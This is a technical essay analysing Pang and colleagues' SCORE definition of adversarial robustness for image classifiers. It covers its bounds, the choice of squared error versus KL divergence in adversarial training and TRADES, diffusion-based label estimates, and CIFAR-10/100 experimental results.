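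The definition can also matter when the model is limited. Suppose the probabilities are still the original 0.9 and 0.6, $a$ and $b$ each make up 45% of inputs, and the remaining 10% is a third input far from both, where class 1 has a probability of 0.4. Hard-label invariance holds. Suppose also that the model can represent only two functions, the true distribution and a constant output of 0.75.

| Model | Standard robust error | SCORE | Clean accuracy |
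|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.242 | 0 | 73.5% |
| Constant | 0.084 | 0.093 | 71.5% |

Minimizing the standard robust error yields the constant and loses two points of clean accuracy, while minimizing SCORE yields the true distribution. An unrestricted model would output 0.75 at $a$ and $b$ and 0.4 at the third input, without losing accuracy. A real network could, in principle, have a milder version of this trade-off, where flattening its output in one place makes it less accurate elsewhere.

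Larger networks should then lose less accuracy. Suggala and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks made fewer mistakes on clean MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as network size increased. They used small perturbations so that the margin condition would hold at least approximately. This fits the idea that a small network cannot be both flat and accurate, but larger networks also do better for reasons unrelated to the definition of robustness. Some adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also reach perfect training accuracy, so a simple shortage of capacity is less likely to explain the lost accuracy at that size.

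Limited data remain a problem whichever definition one uses. SCORE would assign correct targets at perturbed points, but Raghunathan and colleagues show for linear regression that even correctly labelled perturbations can raise clean error when the training set is finite.

Pang and colleagues concede that an empirical trade-off remains. They claim that robustness and accuracy are compatible on average over the whole data distribution, but write that the two can still conflict when there are too few training examples. Their own experiment with 6 training pairs shows this effect for both SCORE and the standard error. SCORE is meant to make the model approach the true distribution as the training data grow, and an unrestricted model trained in the ordinary way will do the same wherever inputs occur.

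## From the new definition to a loss that can be trained

Nobody can train on SCORE directly with photographs, because its target at a perturbed point is an unknown label distribution. Pang and colleagues therefore bound SCORE by quantities that use only the original target. The bounds lead them to replace KL divergence with squared error in otherwise ordinary adversarial training. The bounds are correct, but the resulting loss lacks SCORE's main property, because the true distribution does not generally minimise it.

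### The gradient that SCORE requires

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Under SCORE this gradient has a second term, because the target moves along with the input:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{KL}=\sum_y p_d(y|x)\Big[-\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x)+\nabla_x\log p_d(y|x)\,\big(\log p_d(y|x)-\log p_\theta(y|x)\big)\Big].$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x)$ comes from the network, while $\nabla_x\log p_d(y|x)$ is a property of the data distribution. Suppose the input is a single number, the true probability of class 1 is 0.75 and rises by 0.5 per unit of input, and the model outputs a constant 0.6. The model's gradient is zero, so an attack without the data gradient would not move the input. Yet the divergence rises at a rate of about 0.35 per unit, because the true probability moves away from the model's output.

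An accurate data gradient would not be enough, because the formula also contains the probabilities $p_d(y|x)$ themselves, and the weight update uses them as its target at the worst point. Adding up the changes in log probability along a path from $x$ to $x'$ would still require the probabilities at $x$, which are also unknown because a photograph normally has only one label.

Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the data gradient. By Bayes' rule,

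$$\log p_d(y|x)=\log p_d(x|y)+\log p_d(y)-\log p_d(x).$$

The overall class frequency $p_d(y)$ does not depend on $x$, so its gradient is zero. The data gradient is therefore the gradient of the first term on the right minus the gradient of the last. Statisticians call each of these two gradients a "score". The first is the direction in which an image becomes more probable among images of class $y$, and the last is the direction in which it becomes more probable among all images. Denoising score matching estimates scores by adding random noise to training images and training a network to predict the noise.

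Their network generated high-quality images, but its estimates had high variance when used to train a classifier. They give no figures and did not pursue the method, though they call it promising. One likely difficulty is that the label gradient is a small difference between two large score vectors. If each score has length 100 and their difference has length 2, independent errors of 1% in each score produce an error of about 1.4 in the difference, or 70% of its length.

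### Estimates from diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they learn the same scores. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, used a diffusion model to estimate label gradients by the same subtraction. They computed the gradients on noisy images and assumed that the label probabilities there were close to those of the clean images. They chose a medium noise level because with little noise the two scores are almost identical and their difference shows nothing recognisable, while with a lot of noise the difference has little to do with the particular image.

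Ganz and colleagues then trained a classifier on clean images with cross-entropy, plus a penalty on the angle between its input gradients and the estimated ones. To first order, SCORE penalises a mismatch between the same two gradients, so their penalty is similar to SCORE's. But it compares only the gradients' directions, so it can be low even when the classifier's probabilities change much too steeply. The method also includes no worst-case search, and they do not present it as a way to minimise SCORE.

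The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% |
| Gradients pointing to the average image of each class | 81.41% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from the diffusion model | 78.56% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training | 82.49% | 37.59% |

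The estimated gradients produced considerable robustness without any training on attacked images. They also lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, more than adversarial training did. If following the true label gradient allows a model to be both accurate and robust, these estimates were not good enough to show it. The crude class-average gradients gave almost half as much robustness, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on an accurate estimate. The comparison also makes the method look better against adversarial training than it should, because Pang and colleagues reached 48.39% robust accuracy by adversarially training the same architecture.

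Results differed for a vision transformer, a network type that usually needs more training data. The diffusion gradients raised its clean accuracy from 80.51% to 85.75% and its robust accuracy from almost zero to 22.1%. Ganz and colleagues suspect that the penalty restrained a network that was too flexible for such a small dataset.

A diffusion model can also estimate the label probabilities themselves. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, built a classifier this way:

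1. Add noise to the image at many different levels.
2. For each class, ask the diffusion model to predict the noise on the assumption that the image belongs to that class.
3. Average the squared prediction errors for each class. A small error means that the image is probable under that class.
4. Convert the errors into label probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming equally common classes.

On 512 CIFAR-10 test images, this classifier had 93.55% clean accuracy and 35.94% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A network adversarially trained with generated images had 93.36% and 70.90% on the same sample. In a separate calculation, Chen and colleagues replaced the trained diffusion model with an optimal one and obtained 100% robust accuracy. That optimal model used the test images and their labels as well as the training set. It favours the class whose stored examples lie closest to the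 input, much like the nearest-member classifier of Yang and colleagues. The result therefore shows that the images are well separated, but it does not show that a model can learn the probabilities from a training set.

The 35.94% figure suggests a serious problem with using such estimates as targets for SCORE. For about 64% of the images, the perturbation set contains a point where the estimate favours a wrong label. SCORE's inner search looks for points where the model and the target disagree, so it would tend to find these mistakes, and training would then push the model towards them.

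Chen and colleagues raised robust accuracy to 75.67% by first altering each image, by up to 8/255 per pixel value, to make it more probable under the diffusion model. Clean accuracy fell to 89.85%. Exact gradients took too much memory for the five alteration steps, so they attacked this version with approximate gradients. With a single step, exact and approximate gradients gave nearly the same robust accuracy, 69.53% and 69.92%.

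The computation required is another obstacle. The basic method runs the diffusion model once for every class at every noise level, and SCORE would need the result at every step of every attack during training. Chen and colleagues modified the network to handle all classes in one pass. Using fewer noise levels hardly affected clean accuracy but significantly reduced robust accuracy.

Label probabilities are much easier to get from an ordinary classifier, since training with cross-entropy makes its outputs approach the true probabilities on the training distribution. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce such outputs from a teacher network. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) suggests that a teacher trained only on natural images gives poor probability estimates on attacked ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) found in experiments that the student's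 robustness dropped drastically when the soft labels came from an ordinarily trained teacher instead of a robust one. A robust teacher avoids this problem but brings back the bias that SCORE was meant to remove, because the teacher was trained with the standard robust error.

More recent work uses diffusion models for other purposes. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on the internal features of a fixed diffusion model. These classifiers take little compute to train and are somewhat robust, but their clean and robust accuracy remain below those of the best adversarially trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds diffusion features and generated images to adversarial training and reports better robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The features and generated images help a network learn,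 but they don't provide the true label probabilities at a perturbed point.

### Bounding SCORE with a distance

Pang and colleagues avoid the unknown gradient by replacing KL divergence with a distance $D$. A distance is symmetric, is zero only between identical distributions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. KL divergence violates the triangle inequality. For example, the divergence between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for class 1 is 0.226, but the divergences from 0.9 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 0.6 add up to only $0.072+0.050=0.122$.

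Let $R$ be the standard robust error with $D$ in place of KL divergence, and $S$ the corresponding SCORE. A third quantity measures how much the true probabilities change within the perturbation set:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}D\big(p_d(y|x),\,p_d(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

$C$ depends on the data and on $B(x)$, but not on the model. For any perturbed point $x'$, the triangle inequality gives

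$$D\big(p_d(y|x'),p_\theta(y|x')\big)\le D\big(p_d(y|x'),p_d(y|x)\big)+D\big(p_d(y|x),p_\theta(y|x')\big).$$

Taking the maximum over $x'$ can only increase the right-hand side further if each term gets its own worst point. Averaging over inputs then gives $S\le C+R$. The same argument works for the other two sides of the triangle, so $R\le C+S$ and $C\le R+S$. Together these inequalities are Theorem 1:

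$$|R-C|\;\le\; S\;\le\; R+C.$$

The upper bound is the reason for training on $R$. Since $C$ is fixed, reducing $R$ lowers this bound on SCORE, and $R$ can be computed without a target at the perturbed point. Pang and colleagues compare this to variational learning, which also optimises a bound in place of an intractable quantity.

However, a lower ceiling doesn't imply a lower SCORE. In the earlier two-point example, the class-1 probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If $D$ is the absolute difference in class-1 probability, then $C=0.3$.

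| Model | $R$ | Lower bound on SCORE | SCORE | Upper bound on SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Constant 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Moving from the true distribution to the constant halves $R$ and lowers the ceiling from 0.60 to 0.45, but SCORE rises from 0 to 0.15. The ceiling also cannot fall below $C$, which is 0.3 here, twice the constant model's SCORE. If training could reduce $R$ to zero, both bounds would equal $C$, and so would SCORE.

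### Squared error keeps the old bias

Plain distances trained poorly in Pang and colleagues' experiments, so they extended the result to functions of a distance. Theorem 2 covers any convex increasing function $\phi$, such as the square:

$$|S-C|\;\le\;\phi^{-1}\big(R^{\phi\circ D}\big),$$

where $R^{\phi\circ D}$ is the standard robust error with $\phi(D)$ as its loss. The proof starts from Theorem 1, which implies $|S-C|\le R$. An increasing function leaves the worst point where it was, and for a convex function the average of the squares, say, is at least the square of the average. Hence $\phi(R)\le R^{\phi\circ D}$, and inverting $\phi$ gives the theorem.

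With the squared difference in class-1 probability, the true distribution has a standard robust error of $0.3^2=0.09$ and the constant 0.75 has $0.15^2=0.0225$. As with KL divergence, 0.75 is the only optimum, because the average squared gap from the two targets is smallest at their mean. With the plain absolute difference, any constant between 0.6 and 0.9 is optimal.

Theorem 2 allows this outcome because it bounds the distance between SCORE and $C$, not between SCORE and zero. In the example, both models meet the bound exactly. For the constant, $|0.15-0.3|=0.15=\sqrt{0.0225}$, and for the true distribution, $|0-0.3|=0.3=\sqrt{0.09}$. Reducing the squared error moves SCORE towards 0.3 and away from its minimum.

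Squared error and KL divergence produce the same kind of bias, because for a fixed rule for moving inputs, the same weighted average of label distributions minimizes both. Replacing one loss with the other therefore does not turn local invariance into local equivariance. As argued earlier, the bias need not change any predicted label when the most probable label is constant throughout $B(x)$, and this holds for both losses.

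The theory doesn't single out squared error either. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, also satisfies Theorem 2 because its square root is a distance. KL divergence itself comes under a similar bound through Pinsker's inequality, $\tfrac12\|P-Q\|_1^2\le\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$. Applying it to the squared $\ell_1$ distance gives Corollary 1:

$$\big|S^{\ell_1}-C^{\ell_1}\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{2R_{\text{Madry}}}.$$

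In the two-point example, the $\ell_1$ distance is twice the difference in class-1 probability, so $C^{\ell_1}=0.6$. For the constant model, the left-hand side is 0.30 and the right-hand side is $\sqrt{2\times0.063}=0.36$. So the loss that Pang and colleagues want to replace has nearly the same guarantee as its replacement.

### How close TRADES is to the standard loss

Theorem 3 compares TRADES, with its clean loss and its penalty weighted by $\beta$, to the standard robust error when both use the same distance. For every model and every $\beta\ge1$,

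$$R\;\le\;R_{\text{TRADES}}\;\le\;(1+2\beta)\,R.$$

For the lower bound, the distance from the target $p_d(y|x)$ to the output at $x'$ is at most the distance from the target to the output at $x$ plus the distance from the output at $x$ to the output at $x'$. These two distances are the two terms of TRADES. For the upper bound, the distance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ is at most the sum of their distances from the target. Each of those is at most the largest distance from the target over the perturbation set, which also contains $x$.

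The theorem shows that if one loss approaches zero, the other does too, and Pang and colleagues conclude that the results for one loss carry over to the other. But at $\beta=6$, the value they use in their basic experiments, the upper bound is 13 times the lower one, a gap wide enough for the losses to rank models differently. In the two-point example, compare a model that outputs 0.78 and 0.72 with one that outputs 0.5 at both points. The first has a lower standard robust error (0.18 versus 0.25) but a higher TRADES loss (0.48 versus 0.25), because TRADES heavily penalises the small change from 0.78 to 0.72.

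### Overfitting and early stopping

Adversarial training often goes on too long. Rice and colleagues (2020), discussed by Pang and colleagues, observed that clean and robust accuracy can both rise at first before the network overfits. Stopping early narrows the gap between robust performance on training and test data.

Pang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the lower bound in Theorem 1. While $R$ is above $C$, reducing it can also reduce SCORE. Once $R$ falls below $C$, the model is smoother than the true distribution and SCORE must be at least $C-R$, so reducing $R$ further raises the minimum possible SCORE.

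They showed this on the one-dimensional task where the true probabilities are known, using the $\ell_2$ distance, for which $C$ was about 0.12. SCORE fell during roughly the first 100 training steps, then rose once $R$ dropped below 0.12, even though $R$ kept falling. For a second run with KL divergence, Corollary 1 implies that training should stop before the standard robust error reaches $(C^{\ell_1})^2/2$, but SCORE began to rise even earlier, when the error was near the true distribution's own error.

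The rise in SCORE doesn't by itself explain what Rice and colleagues saw. In the two-point example, a model that moves from the true distribution to the constant 0.75 has the same rise, but its clean and robust accuracy don't change. Overfitting usually also means fitting peculiarities of a limited training set. But the one-dimensional task has the same bias even with unlimited data, because the optimum of the standard loss differs from the true distribution.

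A rough calculation makes the explanation less plausible for CIFAR-10. Here $D$ is half the $\ell_1$ distance, which equals the difference in class-1 probability when there are two classes. Under attack, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 misclassifies about half of the test images, giving the correct label a probability of at most 0.5 each time. If the true probability of that label is typically at least 0.9, the distance is at least 0.4 on half of the images, so $R$ is at least about 0.2 on test data. For $R$ to be below $C$, the true probabilities would have to change by more than 0.2 on average within 8/255. So large a change is doubtful because people rarely see a different object after such a perturbation, though nobody has measured the probabilities. $R$ may well fall below $C$ on the training images, but the damage that early stopping prevents is on the test images.

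$C$ is unknown for photographs because it compares the true probabilities at two points, and a dataset has only one label at one of them. Even if $C$ were known, the training loss would not show when to stop, because randomly drawn labels add their own variance to the squared error. For example, at an input with a true probability of 0.9, a constant output of 0.75 has an expected loss of $0.15^2+0.9\times0.1=0.1125$, of which only 0.0225 comes from the gap between the output and the true probability. In practice, researchers choose the stopping point by measuring robust accuracy on separate validation images, as Pang and colleagues did.

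Pang and colleagues do not claim that their explanation is conclusive, and they cite several others, including that of Liu and colleagues (2021), who attribute the overfitting to hard training examples. If hard examples are responsible, giving them less weight should reduce overfitting without any change in the target, and overfitting should also occur when every label is certain. Under the explanation based on SCORE, however, there should be no overfitting from this source when labels are certain and locally constant, because $C$ is then zero and $R$ cannot fall below it.

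### Less weight on badly fitted examples

Squared error improved robust accuracy in Pang and colleagues' experiments, but the reason may have little to do with SCORE. They mention an alternative explanation, that the gradients of KL divergence may concentrate on examples the network has not learned because KL divergence contains the logarithm of the model's probability.

The effect is easy to calculate for two classes. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the training label, and let the logit be $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the number that the network computes before converting it into a probability. Since $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ per unit of the logit, the sizes of the two gradients are

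$$\text{cross-entropy: }1-p,\qquad \text{squared loss }(1-p)^2\text{: }\;2p(1-p)^2.$$

| Probability of the training label | Gradient under cross-entropy | Gradient under squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Cross-entropy gives the worst-fitted examples the most influence on the weight updates. With squared loss, an example's influence peaks when the model gives the correct class a probability of one third, and almost disappears when the model is badly wrong. If the correct class has a probability of 0.1 in one example and 0.75 in nine others, the first example supplies 29% of the total influence under cross-entropy but 16% under squared loss.

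This could matter a lot in adversarial training, where many attacked images stay badly fitted for a long time and some are ambiguous or mislabelled. A loss that mostly ignores them leaves more of the network's capacity for images it can learn to classify robustly. It would also reduce overfitting if Liu and colleagues are right about hard examples. None of this requires uncertain labels or a new definition of robustness.

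A small trial by Pang and colleagues gives some evidence against both explanations in their simplest form. They trained networks with several losses at three learning rates and tested them with a 10-step PGD attack. Training with squared $\ell_2$ error gave a higher best robust accuracy than training with KL divergence, but squared $\ell_1$ distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence gave lower ones. Theorem 2 applies to all three alternatives, so it cannot explain why only one of them helped. The gradient argument also applies to all three, since with a one-hot target the squared $\ell_1$ distance is $4(1-p)^2$ for any number of classes, and Jensen–Shannon divergence also has a smaller gradient with respect to the true-class logit at $p=0.1$ than at $p=0.5$. The differences in accuracy were only a few points, so the trial is weak evidence.

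With ten classes, squared $\ell_2$ error also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong labels, which may contribute. Suppose the correct label gets 0.4. If a single wrong label gets the other 0.6, the loss is $0.36+0.36=0.72$, and the model is wrong. If the nine wrong labels share the 0.6 equally, the loss is 0.40, and the model is right. Cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases, and the squared $\ell_1$ distance is 1.44 in both. Squared $\ell_2$ error thus adds a penalty for concentrating probability on the most likely wrong label, which is usually the one an attack reaches first.

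A direct test would be to train with cross-entropy but multiply each example's gradient by $2p(1-p)$, which exactly reproduces the two-class weighting of squared loss. If this gave the same improvement, the weighting would be enough to explain it. Comparing the losses on artificial data whose labels are certain would separate the effect of the weighting from any effect of varying label probabilities.

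### When a lower loss means fewer mistakes

For either loss, it remains to ask whether reducing the worst-case surrogate also reduces the number of mistakes under attack. Frank answers this for two classes. Let $\phi(\alpha)$ now be the loss when the classifier's score for the correct label is $\alpha$, which is positive when the classifier is right. Consider a point where both labels are equally likely. A surrogate is reliable for every data distribution if and only if some score does better on average there than a score of zero:

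$$\inf_\alpha \tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big)<\phi(0).$$

A surrogate loss is "reliable" if driving its worst-case value to the minimum always drives the robust error to its minimum too. No convex loss is reliable, which rules out cross-entropy because it is convex in the logit. Squared loss is not convex in the logit, but it also fails. When the two labels are equally likely, its average is $\tfrac12\big((1-p)^2+p^2\big)$, which is smallest at $p=\tfrac12$, where the logit is zero.

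The same reasoning applies to every loss that is minimised by the true probabilities. When both labels are equally likely, such a loss is lowest at an output of one half, so no other score gives a lower average loss than zero. Pang and colleagues want a model that outputs the true probabilities, and any loss that achieves this fails Frank's condition for some distributions. Losses that meet the condition are lower on average for a definite answer, even when the labels are evenly split. For example, the shifted sigmoid $1/(1+e^{\alpha-1})$ equals 0.73 at a score of zero, but its average over the two labels approaches 0.5 as the score moves far from zero in either direction.

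Cross-entropy and squared loss can still be reliable for a particular distribution, and for continuous inputs this depends on whether the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. Frank's newer results also give the rate. Suppose that, under an optimal attack, the more likely label always has a probability of at least $\tfrac12+a$. Then the excess robust error is at most

$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\tfrac12-a)}$$

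times the excess surrogate loss, where $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ is the lowest possible average loss when one label has probability $\eta$. For squared loss, $C^*_\phi(\eta)=\eta(1-\eta)$, so the denominator is simply $a^2$.

The two losses have different scales, so a fair comparison expresses the excess as a share of the loss at an output of one half. With an excess of 1% of that value, the formula allows the following increases in robust error above the minimum:

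| Probability of the more likely label under attack | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| at least 90% | 4.9 points | 4.1 points |
| at least 60% | 90 points | 65 points |

Squared loss has slightly better bounds, but both sets of bounds become almost useless when the labels are ambiguous. Frank notes that the leading constant may be larger than necessary. It is also unclear which data distributions guarantee one-sided labels under the optimal attack, since an adversary can move inputs of both classes to the same place.

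If the classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart and the labels are certain, zero robust error is possible and the bound is simpler. Every mistake adds at least $\phi(0)$ to the total loss, which is 0.69 for cross-entropy and 0.25 for squared loss. If the average worst-case loss is 0.1, robust error is therefore at most 14% under cross-entropy and 40% under squared loss.

These results concern the average worst-case loss over the whole distribution. Training measures the loss on a finite set of images, and a low loss on those images does not imply a low loss on new ones.

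## What the experiments show

In Pang and colleagues' experiments, replacing KL divergence with squared error made adversarially trained networks slightly more accurate, slightly more robust, or both. The largest gains in clean accuracy came from runs that also lowered $\beta$, the weight on the robustness penalty in TRADES. In later work, larger gains came from better synthetic training images, longer training and larger networks.

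### Comparing eight losses

Pang and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Mądry and colleagues' method, using eight losses. They tried each loss at three learning rates, which set the size of the weight updates. They then tested the networks with a 10-step PGD attack. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Training loss | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.01 |
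|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 82.74 / 53.02 | 83.21 / 51.52 | 82.65 / 47.45 |
| Squared $\ell_2$ distance (squared error) | 80.59 / 54.63 | 83.38 / 54.01 | 81.43 / 51.13 |
| Squared $\ell_1$ distance | 79.87 / 50.96 | 81.49 / 52.00 | 81.26 / 47.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 79.41 / 51.75 | 81.27 / 51.85 | 80.12 / 49.10 |
| $\ell_2$ distance | 75.91 / 52.16 | 77.98 / 52.74 | 78.45 / 51.13 |
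| $\ell_1$ distance | 58.51 / 43.87 | 64.88 / 46.77 | 70.02 / 47.76 |
| $\ell_\infty$ distance | 58.34 / 43.71 | 59.75 / 45.02 | 65.65 / 46.36 |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence | 53.06 / 40.08 | 55.27 / 41.86 | 68.50 / 46.49 |

The last four losses are plain distances, and they performed worst. None reached 79% clean accuracy, and only the $\ell_2$ distance exceeded 48% robust accuracy. Yet these four are the only losses for which Theorem 1 bounds SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues attribute the poor results to plain distances growing too slowly as the error increases.

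Squared error had higher robust accuracy than KL divergence at every learning rate. Its clean accuracy was two points lower at a rate of 0.1 and about the same at 0.05. The learning rate mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. With KL divergence, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced robust accuracy by 5.6 points. For their main experiments, Pang and colleagues used 0.1 for KL divergence and 0.05 for squared error, so each loss had a rate that suited it. They describe this first comparison as qualitative, and its 10-step attack is much weaker than AutoAttack.

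### Repeated runs with a small network

The most careful comparison also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but with five runs per setting and AutoAttack at 8/255. Each network trained for 110 epochs against a 10-step PGD attack, and TRADES used $\beta=6$. Pang and colleagues kept the version from each run that was most robust on separate validation images. The table gives means and standard deviations.

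| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | KL divergence | 82.46 ± 0.41% | 48.39 ± 0.14% |
| Mądry and colleagues | Squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14% | 49.41 ± 0.27% |
| Mądry and colleagues | Squared error, clipped | 82.80 ± 0.16% | 49.63 ± 0.17% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47 ± 0.12% | 49.14 ± 0.16% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05% | 49.44 ± 0.35% |
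| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 ± 0.14% | 49.57 ± 0.28% |

Squared error raised robust accuracy by 1.0 point with Mądry and colleagues' method and clean accuracy by 2.0 points with TRADES. Both gains are far larger than the variation between runs. In each case, the other accuracy changed by about 0.3 points, which is less than twice the standard error of the change and could be due to chance.

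In the clipped rows, Pang and colleagues also clipped the loss values, at 0.4 for Mądry and colleagues' method and 0.3 for TRADES. This helped a little, but they give no results for KL divergence with clipping, so the unclipped rows are the fairer comparison.

The TRADES result is harder to interpret, because $\beta=6$ balances clean accuracy and robustness differently under the two losses. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.3 under attack. Before weighting, the robustness penalty is 7.5 times the clean loss with cross-entropy and KL divergence, and 36 times with squared error in both terms. Changing the loss could therefore have a similar effect to changing $\beta$.

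Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that a different balance between clean and robust accuracy doesn't explain the whole gain. At the rate they found between $\beta=5$ and $\beta=2$ with KL divergence, raising clean accuracy by 2.0 points would lower robust accuracy by about 1.4 points, whereas squared error didn't measurably lower it. The estimate is rough because they tested with 20-step PGD instead of AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' method has no $\beta$, so its gain must have another source.

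Pang and colleagues tested whether squared error merely weakened the gradients that attacks use. They trained larger networks with squared error and attacked them using 40-step PGD, with perturbation sizes from 0 up to the full brightness range. Accuracy fell to zero as the perturbations grew, so the gradients were still useful to the attack.

The repeated runs are good evidence that squared error is a somewhat better training loss for this network, but weak evidence for SCORE itself, because no test on photographs measured whether the network's probabilities follow the true label distribution. A loss that simply gives less weight to badly fitted examples could produce the same accuracies.

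### Adding generated images

The larger experiments build on *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), which added a million generated images to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The generated images came from DDPM, an early diffusion model trained only on the original training set. Each training batch contained three original images for every seven generated ones. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES improved from 84.32% to 85.97% clean accuracy and from 54.44% to 60.73% robust accuracy.

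DDPM, a generative model, can produce useful new images after training on only 50,000. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 of its images and used features from a neural network to find the most similar other image to each. The closest match was a training image in 22% of cases, a test image in 20% and another generated image in 58%. For images made with CutMix, a simpler technique that pastes part of one training image into another, the closest match was a training image in 84% of cases and a test image in only 4%. DDPM images evidently resemble unseen photographs about as much as they resemble the ones DDPM was trained on.

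Pang and colleagues used the same million images and replaced KL divergence in TRADES with squared error. They also tested CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and WideResNet-70-16, a much deeper and wider network. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at 8/255, both in percent.

| Dataset | Network | Rebuffi and colleagues | Squared error, $\beta=3$ | Squared error, $\beta=4$ |
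|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 85.97 / 60.73 | 88.61 / 61.04 | 88.10 / 61.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 86.94 / 63.58 | 89.01 / 63.35 | 88.57 / 63.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.18 / 30.81 | 63.66 / 31.08 | 62.08 / 31.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 60.46 / 33.49 | 65.56 / 33.05 | 63.99 / 33.65 |

At $\beta=3$, clean accuracy rose by 2.1 to 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.5 to 5.1 points on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy rose or fell by less than half a point. At $\beta=4$, the gains in clean accuracy were smaller, but robust accuracy rose in all four rows. With $\ell_2$ perturbations of 128/255 on CIFAR-10, the WideResNet-28-10 at $\beta=3$ raised clean accuracy from the baseline's 90.24% to 91.52% and robust accuracy from 77.37% to 77.89%.

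The gains in robust accuracy are partly due to chance. The WideResNet-28-10 networks in the table had 61.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\beta=3$ and 61.51% at $\beta=4$, but the averages over repeated runs were 60.89% and 61.11%. These averages are 0.2 to 0.4 points above the baseline.

Rebuffi and colleagues also achieved better results than this baseline. With CutMix added, their WideResNet-28-10 had 87.33% clean accuracy and the same 60.73% robust accuracy, which halves the advantage of squared error at $\beta=3$. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 88.54% clean accuracy and 64.20% robust accuracy. Compared with that network, squared error at $\beta=3$ gained 0.5 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues left CutMix out because they found that its benefit may depend on its implementation, so it is unknown how much it would have improved the networks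 they trained.

### Separating the loss from beta

Pang and colleagues took the baseline's accuracies from the earlier paper instead of retraining it with KL divergence under their own settings. Their comparison omits the baseline's $\beta$, but it shows that the baseline trained for 800 epochs in batches of 1,024 images, while the squared-error networks trained for 400 epochs in batches of 512.

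Their own results show how much $\beta$ matters. With squared error and the WideResNet-28-10, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.64% at $\beta=6$ and 88.60% at $\beta=3$. TRADES users commonly choose 5 or 6 for CIFAR-10, so there are two obvious ways to divide up the gain of 2.63 points over the baseline:

| Assumed $\beta$ of the baseline | Gain at the same $\beta$ | Further gain from lowering $\beta$ to 3 |
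|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.67 points | 1.96 points |
| 5 | 1.22 points | 1.41 points |

On either assumption, lowering $\beta$ accounts for more than half of the gain in clean accuracy. The rest combines the effect of squared error with the effects of all other differences between the two sets of runs. Shorter training probably limited the accuracy of the squared-error networks, so the loss function's contribution could be somewhat larger than the middle column indicates.

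Pang and colleagues report no runs that test whether KL divergence would have gained as much from a low $\beta$. The closest substitute comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They varied $\beta$ with the same network, batch size, number of epochs and number of generated images, but their images came from a newer diffusion model. They describe their method as TRADES, which originally uses KL divergence, and don't mention squared error when they discuss $\beta$. If they kept the original form, their results show what lowering $\beta$ does without the new loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

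| $\beta$ | Squared error, DDPM images | TRADES, newer images |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64 / 60.78 | 90.77 / 63.23 |
| 5 | 87.19 / 61.05 | 91.12 / 63.35 |
| 4 | 87.89 / 61.11 | 91.30 / 63.11 |
| 3 | 88.60 / 60.89 | 91.83 / 63.03 |
| 2 | 89.28 / 60.13 | 92.46 / 62.32 |

In both columns, clean accuracy rises steadily as $\beta$ falls from 6 to 3, while robust accuracy hardly changes. Lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 2 removes 20% of the clean errors in the first column and 18% in the second, and lowers robust accuracy by 0.7 and 0.9 points respectively. The benefit of a low $\beta$ therefore doesn't seem to depend on squared error. Pang and colleagues connect it with large networks and generated data, and note that it differs from what Zhang and colleagues saw with smaller training sets.

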